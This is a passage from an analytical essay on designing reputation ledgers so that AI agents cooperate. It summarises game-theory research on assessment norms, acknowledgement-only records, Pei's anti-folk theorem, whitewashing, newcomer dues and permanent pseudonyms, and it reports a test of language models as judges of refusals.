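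However, cooperation can survive in every Prisoner's Dilemma in the model if agents see only how their partner treated cooperators. Defecting against a defector then doesn't appear on an agent's record, so it can't harm the agent's reputation. Leaving out how agents treated defectors helps because those are the entries readers would misinterpret. The Staying norm has a similar effect. In CoopEval, a test of language-model agents in social dilemmas, richer histories also did not help.

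A single bit can be enough to support cooperation if it records the right thing. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, Li and Lukyanov (2025) study agents that interact only twice, first as newcomers and then as incumbents. A newcomer that defects against a cooperating incumbent receives a stigma, which its next partner sees. Some agents are honest and always cooperate with unstigmatized partners, while the rest are strategic. If 60% are honest and exploiting a partner yields three times the payoff of mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which all strategic newcomers cooperate with unstigmatized incumbents, and another in which none do. If the system always erases the stigma before the next meeting, every strategic newcomer defects.

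Clark and colleagues also point to a case in which first-order records work well. Suppose either agent can walk away from an exchange, leaving both with less than they would get from mutual cooperation. An agent then loses out by walking away from a cooperative partner, so the ledger need not penalize walking away. It only has to record cheating, so that participants can walk away from known cheats. This would suit trades in which both agents contribute. It doesn't solve the problem of one-sided favors, because an agent that walks away from a request for help saves c.

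### When agents disagree about who deserved a refusal

The leading eight work when everyone agrees about each agent's standing. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) explains that Ohtsuki and Iwasa's analysis assumes a central authority whose judgments the whole population adopts. Without one, a single missed observation can cause a series of disagreements. Suppose two observers, E and F, both use stern judging and begin with a good opinion of everyone:

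1. D refuses B. F sees this and puts D in bad standing, but E misses it and still considers D good.
2. D asks A for help, and A refuses. F considers this justified. E thinks A refused an agent in good standing, so E now considers A bad.
3. A asks C for help, and C helps. F approves, but E thinks C helped an agent in bad standing, so E now considers C bad too.

E and F now disagree about D, A and C, although E missed only one event. Under simple standing, they would still agree about C, because an agent never loses its good standing by helping, but they would disagree if C had refused A. Under image scoring, the disagreement would never spread beyond D, because the recipient's standing doesn't matter. Considering the recipient's standing lets a rule excuse justified refusals, but it also allows disagreements to spread.

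Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues examined the consequences in a 2018 model. According to a press release from IST Austria, where most of them worked, strategies that had succeeded in earlier models did not sustain cooperation when information was incomplete and agents made mistakes, and in most cases did not evolve at all.

A public ledger would prevent E's original mistake, since E could look up D's refusal of B, but readers that use different rules could still disagree. If C helps D, a reader that uses simple standing considers C good and a reader that uses stern judging considers C bad, even though both read the same entry. This could easily happen under ERC-8004, which leaves scoring to outside services.

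One solution is to publish a shared verdict along with the entries. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models an institution that broadcasts its judgments to everyone. Under any of the four rules the paper considers, including image scoring and shunning, an institution of the right size and strictness can support as much cooperation as stern judging does in the standard model. This result assumes that everyone accepts the institution's judgments, which may be hard to achieve among agents with different principals. A less centralised approach is to replace the good or bad label with a finer score. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) finds that this can stabilise cooperation when information is imperfect.

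### Refusals in groups

Agents often work in groups, where refusing to help a defector also means refusing to help everyone else. Wei and colleagues model this with a public goods game for three players. Each player can put 1 into a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor R and split equally among all three. If R = 2, a player gets back only 2/3 of its own contribution, so every player is tempted to hold back. But if all three contribute, each gains 1.

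Wei and colleagues searched all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule for those that make cooperation evolutionarily stable. With R = 2 and each type of error occurring 2% of the time, they found 656. When they lowered R to 1.1, only 128 remained, and these also produced the most cooperation. All 128 follow a principle that Wei and colleagues summarize as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both partners are in good standing, and a player in good standing does not contribute if exactly one partner is in bad standing. With two players, this principle reduces to what the leading eight have in common.

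Players need to hold back when even one of their two partners is in bad standing. When defectors are rare, they nearly always appear one at a time, so a rule that tolerates a single defector almost never punishes them. What players do when both partners are in bad standing hardly matters, because this rarely happens. Clark and colleagues (2020) arrive at a similar strategy for first-order records, in which an agent contributes only if all its partners have good records. This strategy works only if an agent loses sufficiently less by contributing when others contribute too.

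This strictness could prevent a lot of cooperation in a mixed population. If one agent in ten is in bad standing, an agent that chooses two partners at random will find both in good standing 81% of the time. In a group of ten, all nine partners will be in good standing only 39% of the time. The analysis by Wei and colleagues assumes that defectors are rare newcomers, so it doesn't establish that the principle works well when they are common. Groups that can exclude a defector before they begin would avoid much of this loss.

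Wei and colleagues also find that the share of agents in good standing can collapse. With two players, the share always settles at the same level, wherever it starts. With three, 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. If the share starts above it, cooperation recovers, but if it starts below, nearly everyone ends up in bad standing. This happens under rules that make it hard to regain good standing when few agents have it. For example, an agent in bad standing might have to contribute in a group that contains an agent in good standing, and it may never find such a group.

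The tipping point appears only when agents wrongly receive bad standing much more often than they wrongly receive good standing. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, there was no tipping point as long as wrongful bad standing was no more than about 20 times as common as wrongful good standing. A ledger of signed acknowledgements could exceed this ratio, because 10% of help goes unacknowledged in the earlier example, while signatures would make accidental credit for help extremely rare. Such a ledger would therefore need to give agents in bad standing a realistic way to recover.

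### Language models as judges

Some operators may ask a language model to judge refusals instead of using a fixed rule. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges between September and December 2025. They described an action in the three-player game and each player's standing, then asked whether the action was acceptable. They repeated each case 50 times and called the actions "X" and "Y" to avoid the associations of words like "cooperate".

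When the prompt described only the game and the players' standing, both models almost always approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, much as image scoring would. Wei and colleagues then tried two longer prompts. One described what the leading eight have in common, and the other asked for judgments that would sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Both prompts made the models approve of holding back more often, especially when both partners were in bad standing. When exactly one partner was in bad standing, the models approved less than half the time, although this situation matters most for keeping defectors out.

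Wei and colleagues conclude that these models are too forgiving to be reliable judges. The prompts may have made them more forgiving. Although the labels were neutral, the basic prompt described contributing as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden", which makes it sound admirable. The prompt about the leading eight presented the features of those norms as optional inspiration. The experiment therefore measured what the models tend to approve of, not how well they would follow an operator's rule. A rule for the three-player game has only twelve cases, so an ordinary program could apply it without a language model.

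## Can cooperation last if the ledger records only help?

The condition under which helping benefits the helper assumed that participants notice when an acknowledgement is missing. They may be unable to if the ledger contains only acknowledgements, because when A refuses B, nobody writes anything and A's record does not change.

Suppose agents G and H each receive one request per round, and each has 50 acknowledgements. G has been running for 55 rounds and has helped every time, though five recipients forgot to sign. H has been running for 500 rounds. It also helped in its first 55 rounds, but it has refused all 445 requests since. An agent that sees only the totals can't tell G from H.

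Suppose participants help any agent with at least 50 acknowledgements. If 40% of agents are participants and they see a record 80% of the time, good standing is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6 per round. H keeps all of this, while G gives up 1 per round to help others and keeps only 0.6. A 51st acknowledgement would not bring G any more help, so G does best to stop helping too. If participants required 100 acknowledgements, G would stop at 100.

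### Why long-lived agents stop helping

In game theory, a folk theorem shows that players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) proves an "anti-folk theorem", under which agents that live long enough almost never cooperate, whatever rule they use to reward good records.

In his model, a very large population pairs off at random each round. Each agent's action produces a signal, such as "helped" or "refused". Before an agent meets its next partner, it can erase any signals from its record. The partner sees what remains, but not the agent's age or what it erased. After each round, some agents leave for good, and newcomers with empty records replace them.

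In a ledger of only acknowledgements, refusing leaves no entry, so an agent doesn't even need to erase anything. The donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9 illustrates the theorem. The value of a record is the total payoff an agent with that record can expect from now on, with later rounds counting for less.

1. An agent can always keep its current record by refusing to help, so the value of its record never falls.
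2. Helping costs 1 now. Since the agent could refuse and keep its record, helping pays only if it raises the record's value in the next round by at least 1/0.9 = 1.11 on average.
3. This value has an upper limit. The most an agent could get is 5 in every round without ever helping, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. An agent that never helps gets at least 0.
4. A value between 0 and 50 can rise by 1.11 at most 45 times. Over its whole life, an agent therefore has a reason to help at most 45 times on average.
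5. If agents run for 1,000 rounds on average, they help with at most 4.5% of requests. If they run for 10,000, they help with at most 0.45%.

In general, the limit is (b/c) × δ/(1 − δ) acts of help. It is lower in a mixed population because the record affects only help from participants who see it. With 40% participation and 80% visibility, the limit in this example falls from 45 to about 14.

Participants can't avoid the limit by rewarding each further acknowledgement with a little more help. The most an agent can receive is help at every opportunity, so the added rewards must eventually run out or become too small to make helping worthwhile. The agents with the best records will then be the ones that have stopped helping. If agents live long enough, nearly all of them will have stopped, and a newcomer that earned a good record would find few agents left to help it.

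The theorem assumes that agents' patience stays the same as their lives get longer. Suppose instead that an agent discounts the future only because it might be shut down. If it runs for 1,000 rounds on average, δ is 0.999 and the limit is 4,995 acts of help, more than the number of requests it expects to receive. This could be common among AI agents, since an agent that completes many exchanges a minute has little reason to prefer a payoff in this round to one in the next.

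Pei also derives a limit on cooperation that holds however patient agents are and however long they live. In the donation game, agents help at most a fraction 1 − e^(−b/c) of the time, which is 99.3% if b/c = 5 and 86% if b/c = 2. This limit rules out full cooperation but little else, and Pei leaves open how much cooperation agents can achieve below it.

### Shorter lives and other games

Agents with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they won't live long enough to benefit from it. Pei finds that some cooperation is possible in certain games when agents' lives are of intermediate length. His example divides agents into juniors, which have no cooperative act on their records, and seniors, which have at least one. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with other juniors.

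Each agent therefore cooperates only once and then benefits from the juniors it meets. If agents live for 20 rounds on average, at most about 5% of their actions are cooperative. If they live much longer, juniors become so rare that becoming a senior is no longer worthwhile.

The example also requires that an agent gives up less by cooperating when its partner defects than when its partner cooperates. This can happen when one agent's work is enough to finish a shared task. A junior that is indifferent about cooperating with another junior then strictly prefers to cooperate with a senior that defects.

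Pei shows that agents always defect, however long they live, if an agent gives up no more by cooperating with a partner that cooperates than with one that defects. The result assumes first-order records and covers equilibria that survive small private changes in payoffs. Agents with the most valuable records always defect, because they gain nothing from another good entry. For their records to be more valuable than others, some agents must cooperate with them more often than with other partners. But an agent that cooperates with a certain defector gives up at least as much as it would with anyone else, and it earns the same entry. No agent therefore has a reason to favour partners with the best records, so those records can't be more valuable than others.

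This result applies to the donation game because helping lowers the helper's payoff by c whatever the partner does. Pei (2024), in a working paper also titled *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, notes that games of this kind have some cooperative equilibria, but that these don't survive small private changes in payoffs. They could break down if, for example, the price of A's computing time varied slightly and only A knew the current price.

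Clark and colleagues found that first-order records can support cooperation in games where an agent loses especially heavily by cooperating with a defector. Pei's result rules this out if agents can leave defections off their records.

An acknowledgement that also states the recipient's standing is not a first-order record. Participants could ignore acknowledgements from agents in bad standing, which would give A a reason to help B and refuse D. However, A could still stop helping and rely on old acknowledgements. The theorem about long-lived agents still applies, because the version in Pei's working paper lets entries depend on both partners' actions and records. A ledger therefore needs to include information about whom an agent helped and make old help count for less.

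### Which ledgers have this problem?

Pei requires records to be "regular", meaning that a record changes only when an agent adds a new signal to it. A ledger's records are regular if it omits refusals, keeps acknowledgements forever, and hides both their dates and the number of requests the agent received.

Making such a ledger impossible to alter doesn't help, because A has nothing to erase. Nor does it matter whether A posts its acknowledgements publicly or carries them and chooses which to show. Pei's results extend to agents that can show each partner any selection of their past signals, even if the number is limited. They also hold when partners see only totals or averages, or sometimes misread a record.

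If every acknowledgement has a date, the record is no longer regular. C can see that H's latest acknowledgement is 445 rounds old and refuse to help it. But this works only if agents use the dates. Pei applies his model to the review site Yelp even though Yelp dates its reviews, because few customers will check hundreds of dates before choosing a restaurant. An AI agent could check them almost instantly, but not if it relied on an outside service that combined all of another agent's acknowledgements into one undated score.

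### Making old help count for less

The table compares ways of summarising the same history. It adds agent J, which has also been running for 500 rounds and helped with all 55 requests it received in its early rounds. Nobody has asked J for help since then because few agents need its specialty.

| What other agents see | G (still helps) | H (stopped helping) | J (no longer asked) |
|---|---|---|---|
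| All acknowledgements | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The latest 10 acknowledgements | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acknowledgements from the last 20 rounds | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgements out of all requests | 50 of 55 | 50 of 500 | 50 of 55 |
| Acknowledgements out of the latest 20 requests | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Showing only the latest 10 acknowledgements doesn't expose H, because H can keep the same 10 forever. Pei makes this point about platforms that show only a fixed number of recent reviews. He suggests deleting old reviews instead, for example by showing only the average rating from the last six months.

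When acknowledgements expire, agents have a reason to keep helping because their records lose value if they stop. If good standing requires an acknowledgement from the previous round, a new one is worth 1.30 to G, as in the earlier example with 40% participation. A new one is worth nothing if G's 50 old acknowledgements are enough to keep it in good standing.

How long an acknowledgement should last depends on how often a willing agent fails to earn one. Suppose participants should refuse 10% of requests because they come from agents in bad standing, and recipients forget to acknowledge 10% of the help they receive. An agent that follows the norm then earns no acknowledgement in 19% of rounds, and if acknowledgements last one round, it is wrongly in bad standing for the same share of the time. If they last three rounds and a single one is enough for good standing, that share falls to 0.7%.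 But an agent could then refuse more than half of the requests it ought to grant and usually remain in good standing.

Participants could reduce this problem by requiring several acknowledgements over a longer period, such as six in the last ten rounds. Under that rule, an agent that followed the norm would fall short about 3% of the time. An agent that tracked its own total to keep meeting the requirement could refuse only about a quarter of the requests it should grant.

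Expiry is unfair to J, which loses its good standing even though it has never refused anyone. Counting requests as well as acknowledgements would solve this, but a lifetime count reacts slowly. An agent that has earned 500 acknowledgements from 500 requests could refuse the next 55 and still have a success rate above 90%. Counting only the latest 20 requests would reveal the change much sooner, because each refusal replaces an older entry.

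If the ledger counted requests, a competitor could send A hundreds of unreasonable ones to lower its success rate. Charging a small fee for each recorded request would make this more expensive, but it would also discourage honest agents from asking for help. The ledger would also need to show the requester's standing, or refusing defectors would lower A's success rate.

Expiry has the opposite effect on records of bad behavior. In Li and Lukyanov's example with 60% honest agents, strategic newcomers can all cooperate in equilibrium only if the system clears at most 11% of these records before the next meeting. A ledger that records both help and refusals therefore shouldn't automatically use the same expiry date for both.

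Erasing whole records at random also differs from letting old acknowledgements expire. With random erasure, G would be as likely to lose its record as H, whereas under expiry G can keep its good standing by continuing to help. Pei shows that erasing an agent's record has the same effect on its incentives as replacing the agent with a newcomer. If a platform erased 5% of records each round, agents that run for 1,000 rounds on average would behave as if they lived for about 20. The shorter effective lifespan could allow some cooperation in other games, but not robust cooperation in the donation game, where agents with first-order records always defect, whatever their lifespan.

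### Entries that agents can't suppress

The ledger could record refusals directly, but this would help only if A could not remove them. Pei extends his theorem to agents that don't know whether they will be able to erase their latest signal. Even though erasing sometimes fails, long-lived agents still almost never cooperate if the chance that it works is high enough.

A could also pay B to withdraw its report. Pei gives the example of a business that offers a customer a $10 gift card to remove a bad review, and finds that his results still hold if erasing a signal costs little enough. In the donation game, if A can pay B 0.1 to keep a refusal off the ledger, A still saves 0.9 by refusing. Preventing this would require that B couldn't withdraw its report either. But Pei notes that platforms may have good reasons to allow deletions, such as to remove defamatory reviews.

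Agents might instead choose to reveal their full histories, but this can put them at a disadvantage. Kamei tested this in an experiment with people in *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*. People who disclosed their past earned more than those who didn't if they were sure to meet others who had also disclosed, but they were vulnerable to exploitation when partners were matched at random. The results suggest making disclosure mandatory when people who hide their past and refuse to cooperate threaten to destroy the community's norms. Participants in a reputation ledger could achieve something similar by helping only agents with complete records.

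### Why would the recipient sign?

All these fixes depend on B signing an acknowledgement, but B gains little by signing once A has helped it. Signing may also show competitors which companies B's owner works with, so B does best not to sign unless it expects something in return.

*Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2018) models this problem in a population of 50 agents that play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. After each exchange, the recipient can pay to report what the donor did, and the donor's reputation then depends on that action. If the recipient doesn't report, others assume the donor was equally likely to have helped or refused.

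Donors can predict, with some errors, whether a recipient will report, so they can refuse to help those they expect to stay silent. This gives recipients a reason to report. Santos and colleagues considered 32 strategies, which differ in whether an agent reports and in which of four kinds of recipient it helps (good or bad, and likely or unlikely to report). Agents tended to copy strategies that earned more.

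Of the 16 norms that Santos and colleagues tested, stern judging produced the most cooperation, followed by simple standing and its mirror image, in which "good" and "bad" swap meanings. Cooperation never rose above 20% under image scoring or shunning. Under stern judging, some cooperation survived even when agents gave up 20% as much payoff to report as to help and donors made wrong predictions about 10% of the time. The most common strategies under both successful norms were to report every exchange and to help only recipients that had the right reputation and were likely to report.

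A weakness of this arrangement is that once everyone reports, a donor in the model does slightly better by also helping agents that seem likely to stay silent, because some of them report after all. Santos and colleagues found that this first step away from the successful strategy was unlikely but favourable. If enough donors took it, recipients would again have little reason to report.

Agents could have a strong incentive to sign even if few of them checked whether others had signed. Suppose signing lowers B's payoff by 0.1, and B loses one round of help from any agent that notices it didn't sign. With b = 5 and δ = 0.9, B does better by signing if at least 2.2% of the agents it later asks for help would notice that it hadn't. Helping lowers B's payoff by ten times as much, so ten times as many agents would have to notice a refusal to help.

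However, a ledger that contains only acknowledgements doesn't show that B failed to write one. Santos and colleagues suggest publishing the feedback that each agent has given. But the number of acknowledgements an agent has written doesn't fall when it stops writing them, just as the number it has earned doesn't fall when it stops helping. Other agents would therefore also need to know how often B had received help.

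Experiments with people suggest that even a small cost of reporting matters. Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, let participants report their partners' choices after each round. Reporting was free in some groups and costly in others. The reports went either to the partner's next partner only or into a public record that all later partners could read. When reporting was free, most people reported, and they succeeded in cooperating.

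Kamei and Nesterov found that people seldom reported on their partners when reporting was costly. If only the next partner could see the reports, groups failed to establish strong norms of cooperation. With a public record, people reported more often, though still only occasionally. Cooperation could then develop because the reports accumulated and became more informative over time. This favours a shared ledger over private messages, provided that old reports still show how an agent behaves now.

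Cooperation also depends on what people can report. *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation* (Nesterov, 2023) describes a later experiment in which people could pay to leave lasting feedback. Ratings and written reviews both increased cooperation, and reviews increased it more than ratings alone. A short description of A's help may therefore be more useful than a signature alone, though language models might respond to it differently from people.

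### Missing complaints on eBay

Recipients may be even less willing to report bad treatment. Pei cites a finding by Nosko and Tadelis (2015) that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative. Surveys suggested that a much larger share of customers were dissatisfied, and many had complained to customer service, so the lack of a negative review was a poor sign of satisfaction.

One reason a ledger might record only help is that agents may be pressured not to complain. According to Tadelis (2016), sellers bribed and harassed customers who left negative reviews, which significantly biased online ratings. An AI agent could also retaliate against an agent that reported it, by refusing to help or by withholding an acknowledgement it owed. The reporting agent would have the most to fear if it regularly needed the other's help.

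Severe penalties can also discourage reporting. In a model by Ali and Miller (2016), players choose whether to tell their current partners what their previous partners did. According to Pei's summary, players have incentives to conceal past defections, so forgiving defectors can sustain more cooperation than excluding them permanently.

eBay also resembles a ledger that records only help, because complaints are so rare. Pei reports that Livingston (2005) found sellers' sales to depend mostly on how many good reviews they had. A large total is some evidence that a seller has often satisfied its customers, but it can't show how often the seller failed to.

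A ledger could make missing acknowledgements visible by having B sign its request before A starts work. If no acknowledgement followed, other agents would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether A had refused or B had failed to sign the acknowledgement. For some tasks, such as running a set of tests, a program could check that A had returned the results and write the acknowledgement itself. It would be much harder to check whether A had given B good advice.

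## What happens when some agents stay out of the ledger?

A defector that stays out of the ledger has no standing to lose when it refuses to help. If staying out earns more than participating, agents have a reason to leave the ledger or never join.

### Comparing the payoffs

Suppose a population contains only participants, who can see perfect records of each other, and defectors who stay out of the ledger. In every round, each agent asks one randomly chosen agent for help and receives one request. Participants always help each other, and they help unlisted agents with probability s.

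A participant's request reaches another participant with probability p, which brings it p × b on average. It helps whenever another participant asks, and a fraction s of the time when a defector asks. It therefore earns

p × b − c × [p + (1 − p) × s].

A defector's request also reaches a participant with probability p, but the participant helps only with probability s. Since the defector never helps anyone, it earns

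p × s × b.

Participation pays more if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

p > c × s / [(1 − s) × (b − c)].

With b = 5, c = 1 and s = 0.5, at least a quarter of agents must participate for participants to earn as much as defectors. If 40% participate, participants earn 1.30 per round and defectors earn 1.00. If only 20% do, participants earn 0.40 and defectors earn 0.50.

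The table shows how the threshold depends on the value of help and on how often participants help unlisted agents.

| Chance of helping an unlisted agent | b = 2 | b = 5 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| s = 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| s = 0.8 | No share is enough | 100% | 21% |

Participants do better than defectors only if the share of agents taking part is above a threshold. This threshold depends on s, the probability that a participant helps an unlisted agent. If helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the recipient, the threshold reaches 100% when s = 1 − c/b, which is 0.8 when b = 5 and c = 1. Participants can then at best tie with defectors, and a higher s doesn't let them do better. If participants never help unlisted agents, the threshold is zero, because two participants are enough to gain from each other.

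Adding unlisted agents that help everyone doesn't change the threshold, since they help participants and defectors equally. But these helpers earn 1 less per round than defectors, so they would gradually disappear if agents copied whichever strategy earned more.

Imperfect records raise the threshold. If participants can see the records of only 80% of their fellow participants and treat the rest as unlisted, the threshold at b = 5 and s = 0.5 rises from 25% to 31%. The threshold also rises if registering and looking up records lowers participants' payoffs. If it lowers a participant's payoff by 0.1 per round, 2.5% of agents must participate even when participants refuse every unlisted agent.

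All these figures assume that registered agents follow the norm. With perfect records and penalties that last one round, those agents have a reason to follow it only if at least 20% of agents participate.

### How participation spreads or collapses

If operators switch their agents to whichever strategy is earning more, participation grows until every agent takes part when it starts above the threshold, and shrinks until none do when it starts below.

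With b = 5 and s = 0.5, participants earn 0.1 less than defectors at 20% participation, 0.1 more at 30%, and 1.5 more when nearly everyone participates. The ledger is therefore most fragile just above the threshold. If 30% of agents participate and a company that runs a third of them leaves, participation falls to about 20% and the remaining participants have a reason to leave too.

Starting a ledger is also difficult. A single company that joins an empty ledger and helps unlisted agents half the time loses 0.5 per round and gets nothing back. If 26 companies out of a hundred joined at the same time, they could make participation worthwhile, but none of them would want to join alone.

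Participants could encourage others to join by refusing to help almost all unlisted agents at first, then becoming more generous as the ledger grows. At 10% participation, agents do better by participating only if participants help unlisted agents less than 29% of the time. This limit rises to 67% at 50% participation and 78% at 90%.

The ledger could also begin in one trade whose agents mostly deal with each other. Since p counts only the agents one meets, a ledger that covers only a tiny part of the whole economy can still be above the threshold within that trade.

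The prediction depends on operators knowing what other strategies earn. A company can measure how much help its own agents receive but may not know how much defectors receive. Participation could then change slowly, or in the wrong direction, even when one strategy clearly earns more.

### What should participants do about newcomers?

Refusing every unlisted agent shuts out honest newcomers, but helping unlisted agents means helping defectors too. It also encourages whitewashing, in which an agent escapes a bad record by taking a new name. Suppose everyone else participates and A refuses to help B, which raises A's payoff by 1. If A kept its name, it would lose 5 in the next round. If it returned under a new name and participants helped 90% of newcomers, it would lose only 0.5 on average, so it would gain overall by refusing. The threshold above therefore applies to an agent that changes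 its name after every refusal, just as it does to one that never registered.

Participants may not have much reason to help unlisted agents anyway. An unlisted agent has no identity in the ledger, so it can't sign an acknowledgement. If C helps one, C gives up 1 and its record doesn't improve. Self-interested participants would therefore refuse unlisted agents unless the ledger rewarded helping newcomers, for example by accepting acknowledgements from agents that had just registered. But that would make it easier to fake acknowledgements.

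A newcomer can still join by helping first. Suppose it registers, receives no help until it has helped a participant, and then has good standing. If 40% of agents are participants, it waits 2.5 rounds on average for a request from one. It misses help worth 2 in each of those rounds, or 5 in total. With lower participation it waits longer but misses less in each round, so the expected loss is always b.

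An agent that runs for a thousand rounds has plenty of time for this wait, but an agent created for one task doesn't, and a specialist that few others ask for help could wait a very long time.

### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) works out how badly a community must treat newcomers when anyone can get a new name for free. In the model, players meet at random and play the two-sided donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so each earns 1 if both cooperate. A fraction α of players leaves after every round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see every name's full history, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

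If players can't change names, they can cooperate with everyone except those that broke the rules in the previous round, which leads to almost full cooperation. If players can change names freely, one can defect and return as a newcomer, and the others will cooperate with it.

Threatening to punish the whole community, even temporarily, doesn't solve the problem, because in a large community someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

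In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with everyone, while veterans cooperate with each other but sometimes defect against newcomers. A veteran that cheats gains 1. If it then comes back as a newcomer, it loses 2 each time a veteran defects against it, because its payoff falls from 1 to −1. If players live long, veterans therefore need to defect against newcomers only slightly more than half the time.

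When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average payoff under this rule is 1 − α/(2 − α). Players earn 99.5% of the full-cooperation payoff if they stay for 100 rounds on average, 95% if they stay for 10, and 86% if they stay for four. Each player loses a little over half a unit in total, so the loss matters mainly when players stay for only a few rounds.

Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The argument has two parts:

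1. Veterans must, on average, expect to earn enough more than newcomers that they don't want to defect and start again.
2. The cheapest way to create this gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because some of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran.

If a community distrusted newcomers only after rounds in which a veteran had defected, it would still distrust them almost as often as before, because with many players some veteran defects by mistake in nearly every round.

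Dues can take other forms. Friedman and Resnick give the example of eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, a trader without a reputation had to send their card first. AI agents could do the same by having the newcomer finish its half of an exchange before the veteran starts. Limiting newcomers to small exchanges is less efficient, because veterans also miss out on larger ones.

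The results suggest that veterans don't need to refuse newcomers every time. With b = 5, a returning cheat loses 5 whenever a veteran refuses it, so veterans need to refuse newcomers only about 20% of the time. But this calculation assumes that everyone else follows the rule. The participation threshold reaches 100% when veterans help newcomers 80% of the time. If many agents stayed out of the ledger and defected, veterans would have to refuse newcomers much more often.

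As with refusals of defectors, the ledger must excuse a veteran that refuses a newcomer when the rule tells it to.

The longest-lived players cooperate the most in Friedman and Resnick's model but almost never cooperate in Pei's. This is because Pei's players can hide one bad entry and keep the good ones, while Friedman and Resnick's can only discard their whole history. Dues are therefore much less useful in a ledger that never records refusals, since a veteran could stop helping without needing a new name.

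### Fees, prices and permanent names

An entry fee can replace dues. If every new name costs more than an agent gains by cheating, whitewashing is unprofitable, and participants can help newcomers from the start. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee needn't waste anything if the community shares the proceeds among its members. However, members that expect to leave soon won't recover what they paid, and others may stay only to collect their share.

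A fee is also hard to set when some players care much less about money than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a poor player values money 100 times as much as a wealthy one. To deter a wealthy player from defecting for a gain of 1, the fee must be more than 100. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 in total, so it would never join. Similarly, if a ledger charged large companies and individual developers the same fee, a fee high enough to deter the companies could keep the developers out.

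Participants could instead charge unlisted agents 2 in advance for each favour, while helping each other for free. With b = 5 and c = 1, a participant makes a profit of 1 whenever it helps an outsider, and the outsider gains 3 instead of 5. A participant then earns 1 more per round than a non-participating defector at every level of participation. Honest newcomers can get help immediately, and defectors no longer receive anything at a participant's expense. This works only if small payments are cheap to make and newcomers have money. If every agent could easily pay for every favour, there would be less need for a reputation ledger.

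Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a permanent pseudonym. An intermediary issues each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given community. Others can see what the holder has done under that name, but not who the holder is. The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom either, because it can use a blind signature:

1. The applicant creates a pair of cryptographic keys for its new pseudonym and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
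2. It signs the disguised key with its real identity and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that the applicant has never received an identifier for this community, then signs the disguised key.
4. The applicant removes the random number. It now has a public key with the intermediary's valid signature, which the intermediary has never seen.

The intermediary could still guess who holds a pseudonym that appears right after an application, so applicants should wait a random length of time before using theirs.

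In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, players defect against anyone with an ordinary name, so everyone chooses a permanent one. Established players no longer have to defect against newcomers, because permanent names show that the newcomers aren't old players with new names. Everyone then cooperates except when they make mistakes. Participants in a reputation ledger could similarly refuse to help unlisted agents but help newly registered ones, which would protect participants without excluding newcomers willing to register.

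Permanent pseudonyms for AI agents would have to belong to the agents' principals, since anyone can start another copy of an agent. A company with a thousand agents would then either share one record among them or link a thousand records to one identifier. It might still get a second identifier by setting up a subsidiary. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that people could similarly borrow someone else's identity, though they expect most people to be reluctant to lend theirs.

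The ledger's designers must also decide how much activity each identifier covers. If it covers every kind of task, a bad record follows its holder everywhere, but others can link activities the holder would prefer to keep separate. If it covers only translation, for example, an agent that cheated translators could still start with a clean record among programmers.

### Can a few defectors ruin cooperation for everyone?

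Agents that copy whatever earns more might eventually stop defecting, but some agents may defect whatever it costs them. An operator may have programmed its agent never to help, or never updated it after the ledger appeared. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that a small share of such agents can destroy cooperation in a large population, even among agents that are perfectly rational. They assume that:

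- A player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, not on which players take them.
- Each player is either rational or a "bad type" that always takes the same action. Before the game, the players are interchangeable, so no one is more likely than another to be bad.
- The bad types' action is "pairwise dominant": whenever one player takes it and another doesn't, the player that takes it earns more by at least a fixed amount.
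- The number of bad types has a smooth distribution, so any given number is about as likely as one more. In a large population, this holds if each player is bad independently with the same fixed probability.
- As the population grows, the advantage of the bad types' action doesn't shrink to zero, and the effect of one player's action on total payoffs stays bounded.

Under these conditions, all players almost always take the bad types' action in every equilibrium once the population is large enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where players don't know whom they have met, nearly everyone defects. This is true no matter how patient the players are, and even if they see every action anyone has taken.

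This is because a rational player can imitate a bad type with almost no effect on how the others behave. If 100 players are bad and a rational player also starts to defect, the others see what they would have seen with 101 bad players, which was about as likely from the start as 100. Their behavior therefore changes little on average. Since defectors earn more than cooperators in the same population, a rational player would rather defect too, unless rational players already defect almost all the time.

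This may matter only in very large populations. In the two-sided donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, suppose each player has a 1% chance of being bad. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula, rational players can then cooperate at most 88% of the time in a population of 1,000, 28% in one of 10,000, and 3% in one of a million.

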